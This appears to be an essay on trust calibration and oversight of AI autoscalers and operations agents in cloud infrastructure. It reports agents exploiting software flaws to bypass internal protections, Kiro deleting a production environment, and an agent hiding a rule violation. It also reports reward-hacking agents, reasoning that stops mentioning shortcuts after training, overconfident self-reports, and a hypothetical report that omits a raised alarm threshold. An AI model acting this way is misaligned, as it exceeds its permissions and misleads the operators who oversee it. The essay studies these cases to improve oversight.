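In the nearest work in cloud operations, *PACE-LM*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) estimated how likely it was that a language model had correctly diagnosed the cause of an incident. GPT-4, the best model they tried, was right 43% of the time. They asked GPT-4 whether similar past incidents gave it enough evidence to judge, and then how well the proposed cause fitted those incidents. They converted the two scores into a probability using 2,000 other incidents.

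This reduced the calibration error for GPT-4's diagnoses to 8.2 points, from 26.1 when the researchers used only the rating of the proposed cause. Human labellers checked the diagnoses that had been given at least 80% confidence and found 86% of them clearly similar to the true cause. The stated confidence matched that result well, but the labels for the main test came from GPT-4 itself, and nobody tested whether engineers made better decisions with the scores.

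Models have improved since, but *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) found that language models given only incident reports still make up plausible causes. Models also tend to be far too confident when they rate their own work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), coding agents based on three companies' models predicted success rates of 73%, 77% and 61% after finishing their tasks, but succeeded only 35%, 22% and 27% of the time. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found overconfidence and concluded that confidence scores can rank answers but need recalibration before anyone treats them as probabilities. A platform team could use a ranking to decide which proposals to review first, but the coding agents' scores for successes and failures overlapped so much that ranking them would have helped little.

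Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026), in *ARGUS*, gave a language model read-only access to live data from a Kubernetes cluster. It identified the cause of all ten faults they introduced, at least in outline. In an early version, the model output a figure for its own confidence, but this varied between runs of the same fault. The researchers replaced it with a label based on how many data requests had succeeded and how many other sources, such as past incidents, had contributed.

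Of six on-call engineers interviewed, two found the confidence label useful and three ignored it or thought it harmful. One said that showing high confidence too early could "guide the team into the wrong direction". The label measures how complete the evidence is, and a diagnosis can be wrong even if every request for data succeeds. Under the published rule, seven of the ten diagnoses earned the top label, including the only two that reviewers rated partly correct. The three with a lower label were all fully correct. An engineer who read the label as the chance that a diagnosis was right would have been misled, though ten cases are too few to establish a pattern.

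### Prompting people when their trust drifts

A confidence score that is always on screen is easy to stop noticing, and *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* notes that continually monitoring such information can add to people's workload. Some researchers therefore show a prompt only when a person appears to trust the system too much or too little.

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, studied 116 online participants who inspected roads for potholes with a simulated drone. At each checkpoint, participants could use automatic inspection or examine the picture themselves. In bad weather, the accuracy of automatic inspection fell from 90% to 50%, and an on-screen gauge showed the drop. Participants who had only the gauge increased their share of manual checks from 15% to 22%, a change that could be due to chance. Another group also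 saw the message "This choice might not be a good idea" if they kept relying on automatic inspection, and their share of manual checks rose from 17% to 63%. This group became better at distinguishing potholes from clear road than the group without the message. Their overall accuracy in bad weather was 72%, compared with 60%, though that difference could also be due to chance.

The software could time its message well because the researchers had programmed the drop in accuracy. An autoscaler would have to detect its own drop in reliability, and Google's quota system apparently had no signal that its reading of zero usage was false. If it had received such a signal, blocking the quota cut would have been better than warning someone.

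Timing may matter for explanations too. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), lay people answered science questions and doctors diagnosed invented patients, both with advice from a simulated AI. After each case, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

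The researchers then showed some participants reasons for the advice only when their trust was below 5, and showed others reasons to doubt it only when their trust was above 8. The first method reduced under-reliance, the second reduced over-reliance, and both made decisions more accurate at those moments. Always showing supporting explanations did not bring similar gains and made the doctors less accurate. This is unusually good evidence that explanations can improve reliance, although each group had only 20 doctors. Both methods would be hard to apply in cloud operations, because Srinivasan and Thomason could not infer trust accurately from behaviour and had to keep asking participants to rate it, which an on-call engineer is unlikely to do after every autoscaler decision.

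Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi built a chatbot that tries to track users' trust during use (*CRiDiT*, 2026). It keeps one score for the person's trust, estimated mostly from whether they accept its answers, and another for its own estimated trustworthiness, both between 0 and 1. If the scores differ by more than 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the task, it displays a fixed message. Fifteen people used the chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, over 144 recorded steps. On steps where they trusted it too much, the warning message alone left their trust score unchanged 21 times out of 26.

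The warning may have had little effect partly because messages were so common. At the intended settings, 72% of all steps called for one. The software also took the chatbot's starting score, 0.925, from a general knowledge test, while participants' trust started at 0.66 on average. As a result, trust was rated too low at the start of every session, before the chatbot had answered any questions, and the prescribed message for that rating was that people could rely on the chatbot.

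The study has weaknesses besides its size. The wrong threshold was logged in four sessions, and a hidden researcher scored the chatbot's faults and chose when to intervene, so they cannot show what caused a change in trust. The results give some reason to doubt fixed warnings but are too weak to rule them out.

### Making a wrong decision cheaper

Under the acceptance rule derived earlier, p > L ÷ (L + S), a team can make a proposal worth accepting by improving the recommender, which raises p, or by reducing L, the cost of a failure. Suppose each minute of failure costs the shop $200, and an engineer needs 100 minutes to find and undo a bad cut. The loss is then $20,000, as before. If software restores the old limit after three minutes, the loss is $600, and the threshold for a $200 saving falls from 0.990 to

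600 ÷ (600 + 200) = 0.75

The recommender's accuracy hasn't changed, but the owner needs to trust it much less. A recommender that is right 97% of the time now gains an average of $176 per cut instead of losing $406. At these prices, it is still worth following as long as recovery takes less than about 32 minutes.

Rollback would also have protected the owner in the earlier example who accepted more proposals once they came with explanations. With rollback, the six extra good cuts still save $1,200, but the two extra bad ones cost $1,200 instead of $40,000.

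Other limits prevent some failures or slow them down. If a false reading of zero usage reached the shop's autoscaler, a minimum of ten copies would keep the site running on an ordinary day. Gradual cuts like Meta's, of about 5% per half-hour, give operators time to respond. But the same limit on increases would be far too slow, because the shop would need more than 11 hours to grow from ten copies to thirty.

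A manual override helps only if someone notices the problem and the override stays in force, as Slack's did and Reddit's did not.

The engineers whom Senja and colleagues interviewed wanted to extend an agent's authority in stages. The agent would start with a short list of permitted commands and later make changes that could only restrict access, with a person approving actions before they ran. None proposed full autonomy. For an agent that manages capacity, the safer first step would usually be to let it add resources but not remove them.

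### What limits and rollback cannot prevent

A maximum size protects the shop from a runaway bill, but it can also stop the shop from adding the copies it needs in a surge, as with the earlier cap of 20. If a copy costs $0.20 an hour, 40 unnecessary copies cost $8 an hour, while a failure costs $200 a minute. The shop should therefore set its maximum well above any peak it expects and add an alarm for when the autoscaler reaches it. Somebody still has to forecast the peak, so the owner now depends on that person's judgment as well as on the autoscaler.

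Rollback cannot recover lost requests or data. The $600 already includes three minutes of lost orders. If an out-of-memory kill destroys orders that existed only in memory, the loss may stay near $20,000, and the threshold near 0.990, however quickly rollback restores the old limit. Shoppers may also be worse off when an owner accepts cuts. Accepting a hundred from the 97% recommender gains the owner $17,600 but causes about three short outages that refusing all cuts would avoid.

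Rollback can also fail. It needs an alarm that detects the fault, and Judoscale's alarms did not go off for about 12 hours. It also needs free capacity, which another application may have taken. If rollback fails one time in ten, the average loss is 0.9 × $600 + 0.1 × $20,000 = $2,540, and the threshold rises to 0.927. Rollback that covers only the first hour after a change would not reverse a cut made on Monday that causes no trouble until Friday's sale.

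### Approving hundreds of changes a day

Many organisations rely on human approval instead, as CloudBolt's survey found. Suppose a platform engineer receives 300 proposed changes a day, nine of them unsound. Spending five minutes checking each one against a usage chart would take 25 hours. An engineer who did nothing else in an eight-hour day would have 96 seconds per proposal, and would probably spend much less after dozens of sound ones in a row. Chowdhury and Tanvir describe a similar problem among security analysts, whose attention and consistency decline under large numbers of alerts, frequent false alarms and time pressure. Approval can then become a formality, with the engineer approving most of the nine unsound changes. Under Microsoft's guidance, such consistent approval would count in favour of giving the system more autonomy.

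A team could require approval only for changes that rollback cannot repair. If 280 of the 300 are small and reversible, the engineer can review the other 20 for five minutes each, which takes 100 minutes in total. The team would have to decide in advance which changes are reversible, and if it got that wrong, some of the most harmful changes would go through without review.

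## Can an operator rely on a language-model agent's account of its own changes?

An operator can rely on an agent's account of what it changed only where the account matches records the agent did not write. The agent's account of why it made a change is much harder to confirm, because a language model generates that explanation like any other text and can leave out what actually led to the change. Most of the evidence comes from companies describing their own agents and AI developers testing their own models, with very little from studies of operators.

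### How agents differ from autoscalers

When a web shop runs short of memory, a vertical autoscaler can only change its memory limit. An agent with broad access could raise the limit, add copies of the program, restart it, undo yesterday's software release or silence the alarm. At AWS's annual conference, re:Invent 2026, chief executive Matt Garman said agents are flexible because they are "instructed with intentions and goals" (Kelly, 2026, *Trust and security top of mind as AWS CEO Matt Garman outlines*). An engineer can't tell from a goal such as "keep the shop responsive" which of the five actions the agent will choose.

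The choice can also differ between runs, because language models usually select their words partly at random. AWS says on its architecture blog that an agent can be accurate on Monday and wrong on Tuesday because someone changed its instructions or updated the model. Ordinary access rules set a program's permissions once, on the assumption that its behavior will stay consistent.

An autoscaler's log entry can come straight from the calculation that set the number of copies. An agent may write out its reasoning before it acts, then a shorter message for the operator, and then a new answer if the operator later asks why. The agent generates all three as text, and none of them necessarily reflects how it actually reached its decision.

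### What agents may change in late 2026

By late 2026, operations agents from AWS and Microsoft could change production capacity. AWS DevOps Agent gained the ability to change resources in August, according to Classmethod's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*. An administrator first registers a role, which is a set of access rights the agent can never exceed, and switches the feature on. In each run, the agent receives rights only to the operations an operator has approved, and the operator must approve every change separately.

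Capacity changes are a normal part of an agent's repair plans. In Stakpak's *AWS DevOps Agent Review* (2026), a test by another vendor, the agent proposed to confirm that the services were still failing, then update a program, correct a health check and raise resource limits. AWS, which calls the product AWS Ops Agent on its product page, says the agent checks that each action is safe before taking it and confirms afterwards that it solved the problem. In both checks the agent is judging its own work. AWS also promises a record in CloudTrail, its log of the commands that people and programs issue, which is more useful as independent evidence.

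In another arrangement, the agent never changes production systems directly. AWS's developer blog describes how Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, can edit the file that defines a company's infrastructure and open a pull request, a proposed change for a colleague to review. After a developer approves it, the usual release software applies it. The reviewer sees the exact edit, such as a memory limit going from 2 gigabytes to 1.5, and does not have to trust the agent's description of it.

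Microsoft gives sample messages for the two modes of its Azure SRE Agent. In Review mode, the agent reports that an application is slow because of high memory use, proposes a restart, warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime and waits. In Autonomous mode, it reports that it has restarted the application and that memory use is normal. Microsoft's guidance has been inconsistent about which mode is the default for incident response plans. The version described earlier gave Autonomous. Another gives Review for these plans and Autonomous only for scheduled tasks, with a global setting that defaults to Review and overrides both. Operators should therefore check the setting on their own system. In either mode, an agent that lacks a permission can also ask to use the user's permissions temporarily.

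AWS also released a preview of AWS Greenlight on 1 December, as Wheatley (2026) describes in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*. A company writes rules for its agents, and the service uses mathematical logic to prove that the agents cannot break them. This is a much stronger guarantee than a test, which covers only the situations that someone thought to try. But the proof guarantees only that the agents will follow the rules as written. If the shop's rule is "never fewer than ten copies", an agent could still cut thirty copies to ten in the middle of a sale.

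Some vendors want agents to lead the response to an incident. NeuBird AI, which sells operations agents, introduced a product at re:Invent that makes its agent the incident commander and calls in people when it needs their judgment. The company's president says in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) that the agent can help roll out a security patch in "milliseconds to seconds", subject to the customer's policies and approvals. Nobody can read and weigh an explanation in that time, so a person's approval would have to be a standing rule.

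### How Amazon's Kiro team uses its own agent

The most detailed account of such an agent comes from the team that runs the service behind Kiro. The team used the agent to investigate faults in Kiro, which is Amazon's own product, so they had good reason to present the results favorably.

In *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, Somarouthu (2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, when a model's responses were stalling partway through. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. It reported that customers were affected, ruled out other explanations and recommended a next step. The on-call engineer read the diagnosis and replied with a one-sentence decision. The engineer still had a choice to make, because the diagnosis left two possible causes, a production bug or capacity scaling, and adding servers would not fix a bug.

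The agent has read-only access to the team's AWS accounts, so it cannot resize anything there directly. Engineers decide whether to escalate a problem or fix it, and they review the new playbooks the agent drafts after unusual incidents. Although 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read information, this percentage is a poor measure of risk because a single command can delete a database. The agent's access rights are better evidence that it can do little harm.

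The team made the agent's work easy to check. The system logs every step, and each claim the agent posts links to the query that produced it. For ambiguous judgments, the agent asks models from three providers and gathers more evidence if they disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since three models that read the same misleading data may make the same mistake.

In another case, an alarm looked like a capacity shortage across a whole model. The agent matched errors to the parts of the system that had handled the requests and found that 96.5% came from two serving cells, which are isolated groups of servers. The investigation eventually exposed a bug in a system that the service depended on, so adding capacity everywhere would have been a waste. Somarouthu also writes that the other cells had no errors, which is consistent with the 96.5% only if the remaining errors could not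 be matched to a cell. A reader can notice this discrepancy because the claim is a number with a stated source.

Engineers' corrections go into a store that the agent reads at the start of every later session. Somarouthu counts hundreds of corrections against thousands of completed runs. These counts don't give an error rate, because they include only mistakes that someone noticed, and one correction may cover many runs. The software that collects lessons has also failed, once accepting whatever text was pending. A false lesson in such a store could mislead every later investigation. Even when the store works, an agent that keeps rewriting its own instructions is harder to judge by its record, because that record comes from earlier versions.

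### Should agents respond first?

Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, would go much further than the Kiro team and make agents the first responders to every alarm. Tane argues that companies designed alarm thresholds, dashboards and on-call rotations to ration human attention. An agent's attention is less scarce, so a company could monitor thousands of weak signals that nobody would wake an engineer for. The agent would fix what it could, preferably through a pull request with its evidence attached, and page a person only for something new. Tane is building a company on this idea.

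Tane suggests a test that any team could run. The team picks its noisiest alarm, gives an agent read access, and has it post its conclusion before an engineer looks. After two weeks, the team counts how often the engineers concluded anything that the agent had missed. The test is easy to run and safe, but an agent could pass it too easily. Suppose the alarm goes off ten times a day and one alarm in 200 is real. There is about a 50% chance that none of the 140 alarms over two weeks is real, in which case an agent that dismissed them all would get a perfect score. The engineers would also have read the agent's conclusion before forming their own. They should write theirs down first, as participants did in Schemmer and colleagues' experiments, and the team should add some past incidents with known causes.

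Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, replies that an agent on call is an extremely complex automatic controller. A controller needs some complexity to handle many kinds of trouble, but a complex controller is harder to understand when it fails. Hochstein is also concerned that agents do not behave as colleagues would. In a security incident that OpenAI described at a conference, agents used unknown software flaws to get past internal protections and complete their work. An engineer who did that would seem unreasonable, and Hochstein expects agents to become harder to predict as they become more capable.

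Hochstein agrees that agents will fix many incidents, but fears those that an agent tries and fails to fix, making them worse before anyone calls a person. Engineers would then have to understand the original fault and the effects of every failed repair, possibly while the agent is still making changes. Slack's engineers had a mild version of this problem when their autoscaler shut down the servers they were using to investigate.

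The two disagree mainly about whether an agent can recognise that a problem is beyond it. The overconfidence of the coding agents described earlier supports Hochstein. Requiring pull requests, as Tane prefers, would prevent much of the danger, because an agent that needs approval cannot make five bad repairs in a row. But it would also sacrifice much of the speed that makes agents attractive as first responders. A team could compromise by allowing the agent one attempt before it pages someone. Suppose each repair takes four minutes and the shop is losing $200 a minute. Five failed repairs would cost the shop $4,000 in delay and leave five changes to untangle, compared with $800 and one change if the agent stopped after the first.

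### The AWS disruption of December 2025

An agent's choice of action became a subject of public dispute in February 2026. Rosner-Uddin (2026) reported in the Financial Times article *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* that AWS had suffered at least two outages involving its own AI tools. In mid-December, engineers let one of these tools, Kiro, change a system that customers use to examine their costs. According to four people familiar with the matter, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was disrupted for 13 hours. Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* names Amazon Q Developer as the tool in the other incident.

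Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. It said the disruption affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. It called the report of a second event "entirely false". Amazon also told reporters that the involvement of AI tools was a "coincidence", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

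Both accounts of the December event could be true. Hart (2026), in *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*, reports that Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but that it had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made broader than expected. The misconfigured role explains how Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it did. Amazon is right that a script with too much access can also do damage. But the same configuration error is more dangerous with an agent, because an agent may use any of its permissions, while a script runs the commands its author wrote.

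Amazon responded by requiring peer review for production access, among other safeguards. Peer review limits what an agent can do without a second person, whether or not anyone learns why Kiro selected deletion.

The argument resumed in March, when Fortune (2026) reported that internal Amazon documents had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that the reference disappeared before the meeting where staff were to discuss the incidents. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that the cause of that incident was unrelated to AI. Outsiders cannot determine whether AI contributed to the incidents, because Amazon holds the logs.

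### Does written reasoning reveal the real causes?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and an operator who can read it may learn more from it than from the agent's final message. In *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?*, an agent broke an explicit rule and hid this from the user, but its written reasoning showed the violation. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) examined coding agents that earned rewards by cheating instead of completing the task. A second language model detected the cheating far better when it read the agents' reasoning than when it saw only their actions and outputs, even when it was weaker than the agents.

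Training can make the reasoning less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached a model's written reasoning during a training run at Google. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

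| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model wrote less about shortcuts while apparently taking more of them. Suppose it took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and the number then rose by 26%, as the signs in its solutions suggest. Mentioned shortcuts would have fallen from 888 to about 801, which would have looked like a slight improvement to someone who counted only those, while unmentioned ones would have risen from 112 to about 459.

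In a similar run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. But this was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, and the result does not show how often an operations agent would fail to mention shortcuts. Even at the start, the model left about one shortcut in nine unmentioned. Operators also rarely know how a vendor trained its model, so they cannot tell whether something similar happened to theirs.

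Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, still scores higher than any current model on a test of how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. When a model has this ability, the absence of any sign of a problem in its reasoning is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, though the ability does not prove that the model conceals anything.

### Claims an operator can check

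An operator can check an agent's claim about a metric, a log line or a configuration setting against a record. In an example from Agent Control Plane, a system for supervising agents, an agent asks to raise the maximum number of machines in a cluster from 10 to 20. The agent gives as the root cause that 10 is too low for the current batch workload. The example's settings require a human to approve this change even if the agent has earned a high level of trust.

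Suppose an operator receives this request. The configuration file confirms that the maximum is 10, and the metrics show that all 10 machines have been full since nine o'clock. The scheduler's log lists 40 jobs that are waiting for space. If each job needs 4 processor cores and each machine has 16, the waiting jobs need

40 × 4 ÷ 16 = 10 more machines

which makes 20, as the agent requested. The operator can confirm all this in a few minutes. But the log might also show that 36 of the 40 jobs are repeated attempts at one job that keeps crashing. The other four jobs need only one more machine, and the real cause is the crash. The agent's figures would all be correct and its diagnosis wrong.

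An operator can check an agent's claims about timing in the same way. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer asked the company's agent why about 44 tests on a new service were not running. The agent found that they had disappeared when someone turned on a feature flag (a switch for part of a program) that morning. An engineer can compare the time of the flag change with the time the tests disappeared, or turn the flag off and see whether the tests return.

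Operators can check an agent's account more quickly if it links to its evidence. In Grafana Labs' *The rise of agentic AI in production*, the engineer Cyril Tovena recommends always asking a language model to cite its findings, because otherwise it will make up an answer. A citation proves only that the data exist, and an agent can still misinterpret them. Slack's autoscaler, for example, responded wrongly to a real fall in processor use.

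An account can also mislead by omission. Suppose the shop's agent reports, "Raised the memory limit from 2 to 3 gigabytes. Memory alarms have stopped." Both sentences are true, but the cloud provider's log shows that the agent also raised the alarm threshold. An operator who checked only the two sentences would find nothing wrong. It is safer to list every change logged under the agent's role and look for any missing from the report.

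*What a room full of senior SREs confirmed about the trust gap* (2026), from CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, recommends keeping a record of each action, including the data the agent saw, the policies in force, the model version, the hypotheses it rejected, the action and the outcome. Ordinary software can record nearly all of these without the agent's help, but the rejected hypotheses depend on the agent's own account. A log can show that the agent ran a query about network errors, but the claim that the result led it to rule out a network fault comes only from the agent's own text.

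### Claims about motive

Suppose the shop's agent adds memory after a new release and says it left the release in place to avoid interrupting shoppers. Undoing a release does cause a brief interruption, so the explanation is plausible. But perhaps the agent's training rewarded it for clearing alarms quickly, and adding memory was the fastest way. If the release has a memory leak, the alarm will return in a few hours. Either motive would lead to the same command and the same log.

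To test the agent's explanation, the team could replay the incident on a test cluster and change the fact that supposedly mattered. Asking the agent again would only produce another untested explanation. Suppose the agent adds memory in 16 of 20 replays with simulated shoppers, and in 15 of 20 when the site has no visitors. Concern for shoppers then seems to make little difference, so the explanation is probably not the real one. If the agent added memory in only 3 of the 20 replays without visitors, the explanation would be much more credible. Twenty replays can reveal only a large effect, however, and they show how the agent tends to behave rather than what caused its choice that night. The agent may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

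The on-call engineer can decide whether to keep the extra memory by checking the usage chart, without knowing the agent's motive. If memory use is still climbing, the engineer can undo the release. The motive matters more when the platform team considers letting the agent act without approval, because an agent that mainly aims to clear alarms will eventually clear one that should have stayed on. The team can check for this by counting how many of the alarms the agent cleared came back within a week.
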